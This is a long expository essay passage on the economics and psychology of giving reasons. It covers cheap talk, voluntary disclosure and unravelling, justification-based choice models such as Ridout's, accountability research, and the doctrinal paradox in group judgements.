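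She can't credibly convey more than this. In *Cheap Talk*, a lecture for an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) shows that in this kind of example each range must be longer than the one before it by four times the bias. With a bias of £100,000, the second range is £400,000 longer than the first, and a third would be £800,000 longer than the first. Those differences alone add up to more than £1 million, so there is no room for three messages.

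| How much extra the head wants | Most messages the director can believe |
|---|---|
| £10,000 | 7 |
| £50,000 | 3 |
| £100,000 | 2 |
| £250,000 or more | 1, which tells him nothing |

If the head asks for £473,000 and produces no evidence, the director should therefore take the figure to mean only "more than £300,000". He learns no more from the precise figure than he would from "large", even though it sounds more informative. Nor does a vague answer show that she is being evasive, because he might not be able to believe anything more precise.

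The head is worse off because of this too. If she could bind herself to tell the exact truth, the project would always get £100,000 less than she wanted, and her expected loss would be 0.1² = 0.01. With two messages it is about 0.041, because the director often misses by a lot. Still, both of them do better with two messages than with none. In his lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Sobel (2007) says that under a standard technical condition, both sides expect to do better the more messages they can use. He adds that another outcome, known as babbling, is always possible, in which the listener ignores everything and the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful.

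Even a speaker who wants the same thing whatever the facts are can convey some information through cheap talk. A seller who always wants a sale can't persuade anyone that her goods are excellent just by saying so, but a customer may believe her about which of two products is better. In Wolitzky's example, a customer will buy at most one of two goods, and the seller earns the same from either. She gains nothing by naming the worse one, so the customer can believe her, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a referee who wants his student to get a job, whatever the student is like, might be believed when he says that she writes better than she speaks, but not when he says that she is brilliant at both.

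These results assume that people have no objection to lying. In experiments Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang published in 2006, speakers revealed more than the theory predicts, and listeners relied more than predicted on what they heard. So a listener who treats every statement as strategic will sometimes ignore an honest one.

### Why silence can look like guilt

The department head could do much better if she had a builder's quotation to show. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed claims that a speaker can prove in 1981. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), their result was that a speaker who can prove any true claim ends up revealing everything.

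Suppose every job applicant has taken a test that measures ability perfectly on a scale from 0 to 1, with all scores equally common. Applicants can enclose their certificate or leave it out, but they can't forge one. If the employer at first assumes that applicants who leave it out are average, at 0.5, everyone who scored above 0.5 does better by enclosing it. The rest scored between 0 and 0.5, so the employer should now value them at 0.25. Then everyone above 0.25 encloses theirs, and the employer should lower the estimate for those who remain to 0.125. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only an applicant with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain from disclosure.

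According to Sobel, it is enough that speakers can prove they are at least as good as they claim, even if they can't prove exactly how good they are. Being able to prove they are no better than they claim is generally of little use.

The same logic applies to someone who could show how she made a decision. If B knows that the hiring manager has a score sheet and refuses to show it, B may conclude that it contains something discreditable. Her tact would then backfire, since B might imagine something worse than a poor interview.

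This helps explain why people replace their reasons instead of keeping quiet. If the guest who pleads a headache left without a word, his hosts might guess that he dislikes them. Pleading a headache is safer because headaches are common and nobody can check. Courts have their own ways of dealing with pretexts, but the hosts will probably not investigate this one.

But unravelling depends on strong assumptions. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists several reasons it can fail, including disclosure costs, claims the speaker can only partly verify, and uncertainty about what the speaker can disclose.

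The simplest reason to withhold something is that disclosing it takes time or money. Suppose that an applicant loses the equivalent of 0.1 on the ability scale by sending the certificate. If everyone who scored below *t* stays silent, the employer values each silent applicant at *t*/2. An applicant who scored exactly *t* gets *t* − 0.1 by sending the certificate and *t*/2 by leaving it out, which are equal when *t* = 0.2. The bottom fifth of applicants therefore stay silent, and the employer values them at 0.1. Similarly, if an explanation takes 70 hours to write, a funder may leave out the case for a small grant even if the case is quite good.

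### When the speaker may have nothing to show

In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, considered what happens if the speaker may have no evidence to disclose. Suppose that only half of the applicants have taken the test, that taking it has nothing to do with ability, and that nobody can prove they haven't taken it. An applicant with a bad score can now withhold it and pass for someone who never took the test.

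Let *x* be the ability that the employer expects from an applicant who sends no certificate. Applicants who have a certificate will send it if their score is above *x* and leave it out if it is below. Out of all applicants, the silent ones are:

- the half who have no certificate, whose average ability is 1/2;
- a share of *x*/2 who have one but scored below *x*, whose average ability is *x*/2.

The employer's expectation is correct only if *x* equals the average ability of the two groups together:

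*x* = (½ × ½ + *x*/2 × *x*/2) ÷ (½ + *x*/2) = (½ + *x*²/2) ÷ (1 + *x*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + *x* and simplifying gives *x*² + 2*x* − 1 = 0, so *x* = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Silence still lowers an applicant's value, because the employer would value an applicant they knew nothing about at 0.5. But it is much less damaging than when everyone has a certificate. The employer would be wrong to assume the worst, because about 71 per cent of the silent applicants have no certificate and only 29 per cent are hiding a score.

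Repeating the calculation with other proportions shows how much depends on whether the speaker is likely to have evidence.

| Applicants with a certificate | Value of silence | Silent applicants who are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.487 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.414 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.240 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.091 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | All of them |

An incomplete account is stronger evidence against a speaker who could probably have said more. A bank that must keep a record of every loan decision almost certainly has the file, so its failure to explain a refusal is strong evidence against the bank. A fire commander who can't explain why he ordered his crew out of a building may have nothing more to report, so his failure to explain is weaker evidence against him.

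Confidentiality has a similar effect if it doesn't depend on how good the hidden reasons are. A manager's excuse of confidentiality is believable if the manager promised it to every referee before reading any references. It may not be believable if the manager mentions confidentiality only after B complains, because a manager with embarrassing reasons would want to use the same excuse.

A partial account can also mislead, even if everything in it is true. In a model that Hyun Song Shin published in 2003, a speaker has several pieces of evidence, each good or bad, and can disclose any selection of them. Suppose an adviser ran three, four or five checks on a proposal, with each number equally likely, and each check had an even chance of going well. She reports exactly three good results and would have left out any bad ones. If the client knows that she ran only three checks, he knows that they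 all went well. If he doesn't, she may have run four or five and left out the bad results. The chance of exactly three good results is 1/8 with three checks, 1/4 with four and 5/16 with five, so by Bayes' rule there is a 9 in 11 chance that she is hiding at least one bad result. The client would learn more by asking how many checks she ran than by asking for more detail about the three.

### How sceptical listeners are in practice

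In theory, a listener allows for what the speaker has chosen to leave out. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people do this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or say nothing. The second player then guessed the number. The first earned more for higher guesses and the second for more accurate ones. Since the first player could always show the number, the second should have taken silence to mean 1.

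Senders revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough and guessed too high when the sender said nothing. On average, senders predicted these guesses accurately, so they had good reason to stay quiet. Receivers kept making this mistake mainly when they did not get repeated feedback, which is often missing outside the laboratory. B, for example, will probably never learn what the manager's letter left out.

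Film audiences seem to make a similar mistake. *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), by Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, found that films released without first being shown to critics earned roughly 10 to 30 per cent more at the American box office than films of similar quality that critics had seen in advance. Film-goers who understood why there were no reviews should have expected a bad film. This evidence is less clear than that from the laboratory game, because distributors may hold back from critics the films whose audiences pay least attention to reviews.

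Forcing people to disclose doesn't always solve the problem. In another experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), senders had to report their number truthfully but could present it as a long string of figures for the receiver to add up. Senders made their reports complicated more than half the time, and this benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes. Similarly, a manager who sends B forty pages of scoring notes has withheld nothing, but B may still not discover that the interview decided the outcome.

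Dye's model shows that listeners can also be too suspicious, when they treat someone with nothing to disclose as if she were hiding something. The experiment on silence couldn't detect that error, because every sender had a number to disclose. It shows that people tend to be too trusting when they know the speaker is holding something back, but it didn't test how they respond when they are unsure whether she is.

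### Explaining facts that everyone already has

A speaker can mislead without hiding anything. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who wait until the facts are known and then offer an interpretation that fits them. The paper assumes that listeners accept an interpretation if it makes those facts more probable than their default view does.

Suppose the board reviews the hiring manager's last six appointments. The first three turned out badly and the last three well. The board's default view is that she has a fixed chance of choosing well, which could be anything from 0 to 1. On this view, the probability of exactly this sequence is 1/140, and her next appointment has a 50 per cent chance of success. The manager then tells the board that she changed her interview questions after the third appointment, so the early results no longer matter. If her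 chances of success before and after the change were unrelated, the probability of the sequence is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. This is almost nine times the probability on the default view, and her next appointment would have an 80 per cent chance of success.

But she may have made no important change and just had bad luck followed by good luck. She chose the turning point after seeing the results, and with six results there were five places where she could have put it. If the board treats all five as equally likely, the probability of the sequence given some change is 0.0225, only about three times the probability on the default view. If the board also thinks that one manager in ten changes in this way, the chance that she did is still only about 26 per cent.

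Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that this kind of persuasion has a limit, because the better an interpretation fits the facts, the less it can change the listener's mind. At the extreme, the manager could say that special circumstances made each of the six results inevitable. This would fit the record perfectly, but the board would learn nothing about her next appointment, and its estimate would return to 50 per cent.

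Criticism from a rival may not help much either. Even if a critic correctly says that her chance of success never changed, his account fits the record worse than hers. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competing persuaders tend to move towards interpretations that fit the evidence very well, which can leave listeners with beliefs close to those they held before they saw it.

The board already has all the results, so it would learn nothing by demanding more disclosure of them. It would do better to look for evidence that the manager did not choose in hindsight, such as dated interview forms from before and after the third appointment. It could also ask her to say what would count as a failure of the new questions before anyone knows how the next three appointments turn out.

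## Does having to justify a choice change the choice?

The hiring manager wrote to B and spoke to the board after she had appointed someone. But if she knows from the start that she will have to explain the appointment, she may appoint someone else, because some choices are easier to defend than others. Even someone who answers to nobody may want a reason to give herself.

### Choosing the option with the clearest reason

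Economists often model a choice by giving each option a value and assuming that people pick the one with the highest value. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, proposed that people who find a choice difficult look for reasons to favour one option, and pick the option with the most compelling reason. They count anything that influences the decision as a reason, whether or not the person can name it. Their evidence therefore comes mainly from people's choices rather than their explanations.

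Paul Slovic showed people pairs of gift packages, each containing some cash and a book of coupons. He left out one of the amounts and asked each participant to fill in the figure that would make the two packages equally attractive. A week later he asked the same people to choose between them. If only overall value mattered, they should have split about evenly, but in one pair 88 per cent chose the package that was better on whichever feature they considered more important, cash or coupons. They had already allowed for that feature's importance when they filled in the figure, but it still gave them a way to break the tie.

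The wording of a question can also change which reasons matter. Shafir asked 170 people to imagine serving on a jury in a custody case. Parent A was average in every respect. Parent B had a good income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems and a lot of travel for work. 64 per cent chose B when asked which parent should get custody, and 55 per cent chose B when asked which should be denied it. Denying custody to one parent means awarding it to the other, so the two figures should add up to 100 per cent, but B offered more reasons than A for either answer.

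Adding an attractive option can even stop people from choosing anything. The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia for his children, found two good ones in the shop, and left with neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found a similar pattern when they asked students about an imaginary one-day sale of CD players.

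| Players on offer | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony at $99 | 66% | | 34% |
| Sony at $99, better Aiwa at $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony at $99, inferior Aiwa at $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

When the Sony is the only player on offer, its low price is a good reason to buy it. When a better player is also on offer, the low price doesn't help people decide between the two, so more of them put off the decision. People have another argument for the Sony when the alternative is an Aiwa that is worse and more expensive.

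A shopper who sees a second bargain might reasonably infer that bargains are common and worth looking for. To exclude this explanation, Tversky and Shafir offered students real pens in exchange for $1.50 they had earned, with no option to wait. When they offered only a metal pen, 75 per cent of the students took it. When they offered a choice of the metal pen or two plastic ones, only 47 per cent gave up the money for either.

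### Paying to find out why

In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Shafir studied people who would make the same choice whatever they learned, but for different reasons in each case. They asked about 200 students to imagine that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a very cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer would expire the next day, but they could pay $5 to keep it open for one more day. One group imagined having passed and another having failed. A third group would not learn the result until the day after the offer expired, so they would have to pay the $5 to know it before deciding.

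| | Passed | Failed | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the holiday | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| Don't buy it | 16% | 12% | 7% |
| Pay $5 to decide later | 30% | 31% | 61% |

A student who has passed can see the holiday as a reward, and one who has failed can see it as a consolation. A student who doesn't know her result yet has neither reason, although one of them will apply by the time she flies.

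In the standard theory, information is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. Tversky and Shafir asked another 123 students what they would do in each case, and two-thirds gave the same answer for both. So only about a third of students had any practical use for the result, yet 61 per cent paid to wait for it. Uncertainty does not explain all of that 61 per cent, because about 30 per cent of the students who already knew the result also paid for more time.

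These choices conflict with Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which holds that anyone who would prefer an option if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it had not, should prefer it when they don't know. Tversky and Shafir suggest that people are often reluctant to think through what they would do in each case. They found that people follow the principle once they are made aware of their preference under each outcome.

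Tversky and Shafir saw a similar pattern in gambling. Students imagined having already played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and said whether they would play again. 69 per cent accepted after a win and 59 per cent after a loss, but only 36 per cent accepted when they didn't yet know the result. After a win they could play again without risking an overall loss, and after a loss they had a chance to recover. Tversky and Shafir then added $400 to both results of the first gamble, so that a player would be ahead whatever happened. The same reason for playing now applied in both cases, and 73 per cent accepted without knowing the result, about as many as when they knew it.

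The holiday result has replicated better than the gambling result. When other researchers repeated both studies with 890 people online, the holiday effect was at least as strong as in the original. The gambling effect was less than half its original size and could have been due to chance. That weaker result also weakens the evidence from the version with the extra $400, which was meant to show that a shared reason removes the effect.

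### Expecting to explain a choice to others

In these experiments, nobody had to justify a choice to anyone else. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, tested whether having to do so would change what people chose. He asked 372 marketing students to choose among products such as beers and cars. He promised some of them to keep their answers confidential. He had the others put their names on their answers and told them that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification.

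One choice was between a six-pack of beer for $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and another for $2.80 with a rating of 75. Some students also saw a third beer that cost $3.10 and had a rating of 75, which made it clearly worse than the $2.80 beer. Others saw one that cost $2.20 and had a rating of 65, which made it clearly worse than the $1.90 beer. Hardly anyone should want the third beer, and it doesn't make either of the others better, but it gives students a reason they can give for choosing the beer that is clearly better than it.

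| Share choosing the $2.80 beer | Third beer is worse than the $2.80 beer | Third beer is worse than the $1.90 beer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | 67% | 57% | 10 points |
| Expecting to justify | 87% | 53% | 34 points |

The third option affected the students whose answers were confidential, but it affected those who expected to justify their choices much more. Simonson's explanation is that these students did not know their classmates' tastes. Some classmates would care more about price and others about quality, but nobody could deny that one beer was as good as the third option and cheaper. That argument would work on any audience, although it doesn't show which of the two serious candidates is better.

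To see how this happens, Simonson asked other students to think aloud as they chose. One student, choosing a supermarket, had earlier rated the importance of distance 10 out of 10 and variety only 4. The student first chose A, the nearest, but switched to C after noticing that it had more items than B and was half a mile closer than B, although neither fact had any bearing on whether C was better than A.

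Simonson also found that options gained an average of 17.5 percentage points in popularity when they were in the middle of a range. He expected this effect to be stronger among students who had to justify their choices. It was stronger in a pilot study, but in the main study the difference was only 2.6 points and could have been due to chance. In a further study, 100 students predicted that classmates would be less likely to criticise someone for picking a middle option, but not that the choice would be easier to justify. Some described people who regularly chose the middle as "wishy washy". An option can therefore help someone avoid criticism without giving them a better argument.

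### Which audiences make people think harder?

Psychologists use *accountability* to mean the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked when accountability reduces biases in judgement, when it has no effect on them, and when it makes them worse.

The effect of having to justify a choice depends largely on what people know about their audience. In *Accountability*, Tetlock assumes that people generally want the approval and respect of those they answer to. If they know what the audience thinks, the easiest way to get approval is to express the same view, which also saves them from weighing the arguments. If they don't know, and haven't yet committed themselves, they have to anticipate various objections and are more likely to criticise their own reasoning.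 People who have already taken a position tend to put their effort into defending it.

Suppose the chair of the board tells the hiring manager that he values experience most. She can satisfy him by appointing A and mentioning A's experience, without looking closely at the test on which B did far better. If he instead tells her, before she meets the candidates and without stating a preference, that he will ask how she compared them, she has a reason to examine the evidence for each. But if he tells her this only after she has announced her choice, she will probably look for ways to defend it.

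Preparing for an unknown audience doesn't always improve a decision. Simonson's students knew in advance that they might have to justify their choices and didn't know what their classmates preferred, yet they gave more weight to an irrelevant beer. Anticipating objections helps when the strongest argument is also relevant, but it can make the choice worse when a weak argument sounds convincing. Having to give reasons doesn't reliably protect people from superficial influences either. In experiments on how a problem's wording affects choices, asking people to justify their answers did not reduce the effect.

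Hall (2015) cites research that links accountability to more age stereotyping, squandered resources and flawed performance evaluations. Professionals can respond to accountability as students do. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed the text of an advertisement in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, even if other information was more accurate.

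Florian Artinger and colleagues call a decision *defensive* when a manager believes one option is best for the organisation but chooses another to protect herself. Suppose a manager can save £50,000 for certain by keeping a familiar supplier. A new supplier offers a 60 per cent chance of saving £100,000 and a 40 per cent chance of saving nothing, an average of £60,000. She gets one point of credit for every £10,000 saved and loses 5 points in blame if the new supplier saves nothing. She expects 5 points from the familiar supplier and (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 5) = 4 points from the new one, so she keeps the familiar one. She would do the same whenever she stood to lose more than 2.5 points in blame.

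If her superiors judged how she had reached the decision, and did not blame her for bad luck, she would expect 6 points from the new supplier and choose it. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reports benefits from this kind of *process accountability* in psychological experiments, but also points out blind spots in that research. One risk is that people start to favour whatever is easiest to document. Open Philanthropy's staff had a similar worry that public write-ups would discourage good grants with complicated merits.

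### A model of acceptable excuses

The students who waited before buying a CD player may not have known which one they wanted. Other people know what they want but feel they need an acceptable reason for choosing it. Ridout (2020) describes such a person mathematically in *A Model of Justification*.

He has a *true preference*, the ranking of the options he would follow if he never had to justify himself. He also has a set of *justifiable preferences*, which are complete rankings that he thinks a good and reasonable person might hold. From any set of options *A*, he chooses in two steps:

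1. He finds *M*(*A*), the options in *A* that at least one justifiable preference ranks first.
2. He chooses the option in *M*(*A*) that his true preference ranks highest.

Ridout illustrates the model with an experiment that Melvin Snyder and colleagues published in 1979. Participants chose between two rooms where films were showing, one empty and the other with a person in a wheelchair in it. They typically chose the empty room when the films were different, which gave them an excuse to avoid the stranger, but not when both rooms were showing the same film.

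Ridout then imagines a person who prefers film 1 alone to film 2 alone, and film 2 alone to film 1 with the stranger. But when the choice is between film 1 alone and film 1 with the stranger, the person joins the stranger. These choices run in a circle, so no single ranking of the three options could produce them.

His true preference can still be stable. Suppose it ranks film 1 alone first, film 2 alone second and film 1 with the stranger last. He thinks that no good person would avoid the stranger if the film were the same, so every justifiable preference ranks film 1 with the stranger above film 1 alone. Three rankings meet this condition:

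- film 1 with the stranger, film 1 alone, film 2 alone;
- film 1 with the stranger, film 2 alone, film 1 alone;
- film 2 alone, film 1 with the stranger, film 1 alone.

The table applies the two steps to each set of options.

| Available options | Ranked first by some justifiable preference | His choice |
|---|---|---|
| Film 1 alone, film 2 alone | Both | Film 1 alone |
| Film 1 alone, film 1 with the stranger | Film 1 with the stranger | Film 1 with the stranger |
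| Film 1 with the stranger, film 2 alone | Both | Film 2 alone |
| All three | Film 1 with the stranger, film 2 alone | Film 2 alone |

When all three rooms are available, he watches his second-favourite film alone, although his favourite is showing in another empty room. He can't choose that room, because anyone who cared most about seeing film 1 would be willing to see it with the stranger. If asked why he chose film 2, he can say that he prefers it to film 1. This is false, but someone with an acceptable ranking could say it truthfully. If he knows it is false, it is a pretext. He may also believe it, because Ridout's model covers people who want to justify themselves to their "better selves" as well as to others.

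In the model, more pressure to justify a choice leaves his true preference unchanged but makes fewer rankings justifiable. Suppose the stranger can now see him choosing, and he joins the stranger when all three rooms are available. He must have decided that he can no longer justify ranking "film 2 alone" first. The model therefore predicts that he will also join the stranger when "film 2 alone" is the only alternative. With less pressure, people may come closer to their true preferences. Ridout cites a 2010 experiment by John Hamman and colleagues in which people made blatantly selfish decisions when an agent carried them out.

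Having to justify a choice does not necessarily make a person worse off. Ridout points out that people may be happier if they act on their principles, or if others think well of them, than if they get the option they would otherwise prefer.

### Options that can't be justified

The central condition in Ridout's model is *Irrelevance of Unjustifiable Alternatives*. If someone passes over an option he truly likes at least as much as the one he chose, he must have done so because he couldn't justify it. Under this condition, removing that option from the set of options, or from any larger set that contains it, will not change his choice.

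If he can't justify an option, every justifiable preference ranks something else in the set above it, so removing it doesn't change which options come first. In the film example, he can't justify watching film 1 alone when he could watch it with the stranger. He chooses film 2 alone when all three rooms are available, and he still does when film 1 alone is removed.

The usual theory of choice has a stronger requirement, that removing *any* option he didn't choose should not change his choice. He violates it, because he switches from film 2 to film 1 if film 1 with the stranger is no longer available. He never wanted to sit with the stranger, but that option affected his choice because it exposed his excuse.

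An option can be justifiable against each of two others separately but not against both together. In another of Ridout's examples, someone has to divide $30 that he and two other people earned together. One of them earned more than he did and the other earned less.

| Division | Himself | Higher earner | Lower earner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | $12 | $12 | $6 |
| By performance | $10 | $14 | $6 |
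| Equal | $10 | $10 | $10 |

He can defend choosing the selfish division over division by performance because it is more equal, and over the equal division because it rewards performance. When all three are available, someone who cared about equality would choose the equal division and someone who cared about performance would choose division by performance, so neither principle favours the selfish one. If he then chooses division by performance, he must still prefer it to the equal division when the selfish one is no longer available.

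Ridout proves that when a person always picks exactly one option and his true preference is known, some set of justifiable preferences could have produced his choices if and only if the choices satisfy this condition.

### Excuses for bias and selfishness

In 2004, Michael Norton and colleagues reported a similar pattern in hiring. They asked people to choose between a man and a woman for a traditionally male job. In one version the man had more education and the woman more experience, and in the other the reverse. Participants favoured the man in both versions. They denied that gender had influenced them and cited whichever qualification he had more of.

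Ridout explains this with a set of justifiable preferences, which may give more weight to education or to experience but always rank a better-qualified candidate above a less qualified one, whatever their gender. Someone who wants to appoint a man can use whichever of these preferences favors the man, but none would if the woman had the same experience and slightly more education. Each explanation this person gives may mention a real advantage, so an observer would have to compare the explanations across cases to suspect bias.

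People also choose principles of fairness that benefit them. Ismael Rodriguez-Lara and Luis Moreno-Garrido had participants earn money by answering test questions, at a pay rate set at random for each person. They then asked one member of each pair to divide the pair's total earnings. People with low pay rates and few correct answers tended to favour equal shares, while those with high pay rates and many correct answers tended to favour shares in proportion to earnings. People with low pay rates but many correct answers tended to favour shares based only on the number of correct answers.

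People can also use risk as an excuse. Christine Exley (2016) asked participants to choose between money for themselves and money for a charity. They treated risk as a disadvantage when the donation was risky and as an advantage when their own payment was. She also had them choose between risky and certain amounts that would both go to themselves or both go to the charity. No single attitude to risk could explain their choices.

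According to Ridout, they thought a good person would value a dollar for the charity at least as much as a dollar for herself, but might like or dislike risk. Suppose a woman cares only about her own money and faces these choices.

| For herself | For the charity | Her choice | Her excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 for certain | $12 for certain | Charity | None available |
| $10 for certain | 50% chance of $24 | Herself | The donation is too risky |
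| 50% chance of $20 | $12 for certain | Herself | The gamble is worth taking |

Each time, the average amounts are $10 for her and $12 for the charity, but she gives only when neither amount is risky. No generous person could give both of her excuses sincerely, because that would mean valuing a 50 per cent chance of $24 at less than $10 and a 50 per cent chance of $20 at more than $12.

If she had to make both risky choices at once, she might feel that she had to take the same attitude to risk in both. Under the model, she would then keep the money in only one of them. An experiment by Emily Haisley and Roberto Weber (2010) supports the idea that an earlier choice can take away an excuse. They found that people were more willing to choose an unfair division if the other person's small payment depended on a lottery with unknown odds, as if they thought unknown odds were attractive. People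 who had just chosen known odds over unknown ones tended not to do this. Frederick Schauer similarly argued that courts commit themselves when they give reasons.

People may also need time to convince themselves. Uri Gneezy and colleagues asked participants to pick the funniest of several jokes, some of which came with a bribe from the writer. The bribes affected choices only when participants saw them before reading the jokes. Participants who have already decided which joke is funniest can't easily persuade themselves that another one is.

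The model explains all of these results, but Ridout chose a different set of justifiable preferences for each experiment after the results were known. Fitting known results shows that the model can describe many kinds of excuse, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Snyder's participants, for example, never chose among three rooms, so the experiment did not test a prediction about that choice.

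### What would refute the model?

Schelling's trip to the bookshop would refute the theory that people choose the option they truly prefer among those they can justify. Suppose a man would buy either of two encyclopedias if it were the only one available, but buys neither when the shop has both. If he prefers the first encyclopedia to buying nothing, he must have been unable to justify buying it when the shop had both. Removing an option he couldn't justify should make no difference, so he should still buy nothing when only the second is available. But he buys the second, so he must prefer buying nothing to buying the first. He must then have bought the first, when it was the only one available, because he couldn't justify leaving without it. Adding the second encyclopedia shouldn't make buying nothing justifiable, so the theory can't explain why he left with neither.

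In *Rationalization* (2013), Vadim Cherepanov, Timothy Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni proposed a similar model that allows this behaviour. Their decision maker also chooses what he truly likes best among the options he can rationalize, but his rationales don't have to be complete or consistent rankings. He can rationalize an option if he has some rationale for choosing it over each of the others. Suppose the man in the bookshop has a rationale for buying either encyclopedia rather than nothing, and one for buying nothing rather than either, but none for buying one encyclopedia rather than the other. If the shop has only one, he can rationalize buying it, and he does because he truly wants it. If the shop has both, he can rationalize only buying neither.

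This flexibility makes it harder to work out what someone wants. In Ridout's model, if a person's choices between pairs of three options form a cycle, the option he chooses from all three is the one he ranks second, and the option he chooses over it in a pair is the one he ranks first. The man in the film example must therefore like film 1 alone best, then film 2 alone, then film 1 with the stranger. In Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni's model, we can infer only that he prefers film 1 alone to film 2 alone, and he might still like sitting with the stranger most.

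Ridout doubts that Schelling's rationale for buying neither encyclopedia could be genuine if he had come to buy one, and suggests that the story leaves something out, such as a fear of regretting the wrong choice. But Tversky and Shafir's experiments suggest that people often do put off choosing between two attractive options. Their data don't refute Ridout's model, because the experiments did not offer the better Aiwa player on its own and different people answered each version. A direct test would offer the same people each player separately and then both together. Those who bought either one alone but neither when offered both would be acting as Schelling did. They may lack a reason to prefer one player, whereas Ridout's model describes people who know what they prefer and want an excuse for it.

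The model also assumes that people never choose something they consider unjustifiable, however much they want it. Ridout discusses a person who makes a small donation to a university when the alternative is to give nothing, but gives nothing when the university also suggests a large donation. The model can produce these choices if he wants to give the small amount but, once the large amount is an option, can justify only the large one or nothing. A more natural explanation is that he never wanted to give, but was willing to pay a small amount, but not a large one, to look generous. The model can't represent this trade-off, because if he thinks it unjustifiable to give nothing when he could give a little, he must always donate, whatever it costs him.

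## When a group decides, what are its reasons?

A manager who makes an appointment alone can, at least in principle, report what led to her choice. If three managers vote, each may have a different reason, so it is less clear what explanation the panel could truthfully give the losing candidate. Courts often face this problem because several judges have to produce one verdict and explain it.

### Findings that contradict the verdict

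Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent. But by two votes to one on each question, the court finds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he is not liable, even though the first two findings imply that he is.

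The American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager call this the *doctrinal paradox* in *The One and the Many* (1993). *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) cites earlier versions from 1922 and 1952.

If the court rules for the defendant, it will struggle to explain why. Judge 2 thinks there was no breach, and Judge 3 thinks there was no contract. An opinion that cited either ground would give one judge's motivating reason, which the other two judges reject.

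The paradox also arises outside courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. All three think they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can afford the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. Every condition therefore has majority support, yet all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

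A group can also contradict itself over time. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may well oppose these spending cuts, even though the party's two earlier decisions seem to require them.

### Why changing the majority doesn't help

One might hope to solve the problem with a better voting method, such as requiring two-thirds of the votes. List and Pettit proved that no method can meet three fairly modest conditions and always produce a rational set of group judgements. The conditions are:

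- *Universal domain*: the method works for every possible combination of votes, provided that each member's own judgements are rational.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member cast which vote.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on how members voted on that proposition, and it depends on those votes in the same way for every proposition.

A rational set of judgements, in their sense, is *complete*, *consistent* and *deductively closed*. For each proposition under consideration, the group accepts either the proposition or its negation, but never both. It also accepts any proposition under consideration that follows from those it has accepted.

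The three judges show why the theorem holds. Exactly two of them support each of the propositions "there was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there was not both a contract and a breach". Under anonymity, only the number of supporters can matter, and under systematicity, propositions with equal support must be treated alike. The court must therefore accept all three or reject all three.

If it accepts all three, the first two imply that there was both a contract and a breach, which contradicts the third. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach, since it has rejected the negation. But then it must accept that there was a contract, which it has also rejected.

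The same argument works for any larger odd number of judges if we add them in pairs, with one judge in each pair answering yes to both questions and the other answering no to both. With an even number, half the judges can accept "both a contract and a breach" while the other half accept its negation, so the court must accept both the proposition and its negation, or neither.

The theorem resembles one that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about combining people's rankings of options. According to *The doctrinal paradox* (2018), Dietrich and List later derived Arrow's result from a more general theorem about judgements.

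### Giving up one of the conditions

List and Pettit point out that groups get around the theorem in practice by dropping one of its conditions. For example, a group might drop anonymity and let its chair settle any contradiction.

The group might also try to avoid the combinations of votes that cause trouble. Suppose that discussion persuades Judge 3 that there was no breach either. We can now line up the judges so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. Judge 2 is in the middle, and the majority agrees with her on everything: there was a contract but no breach, so the defendant is not liable. With an odd number of members, the majority always agrees with the middle member if the group can be lined up this way, but discussion is not guaranteed to make that possible.

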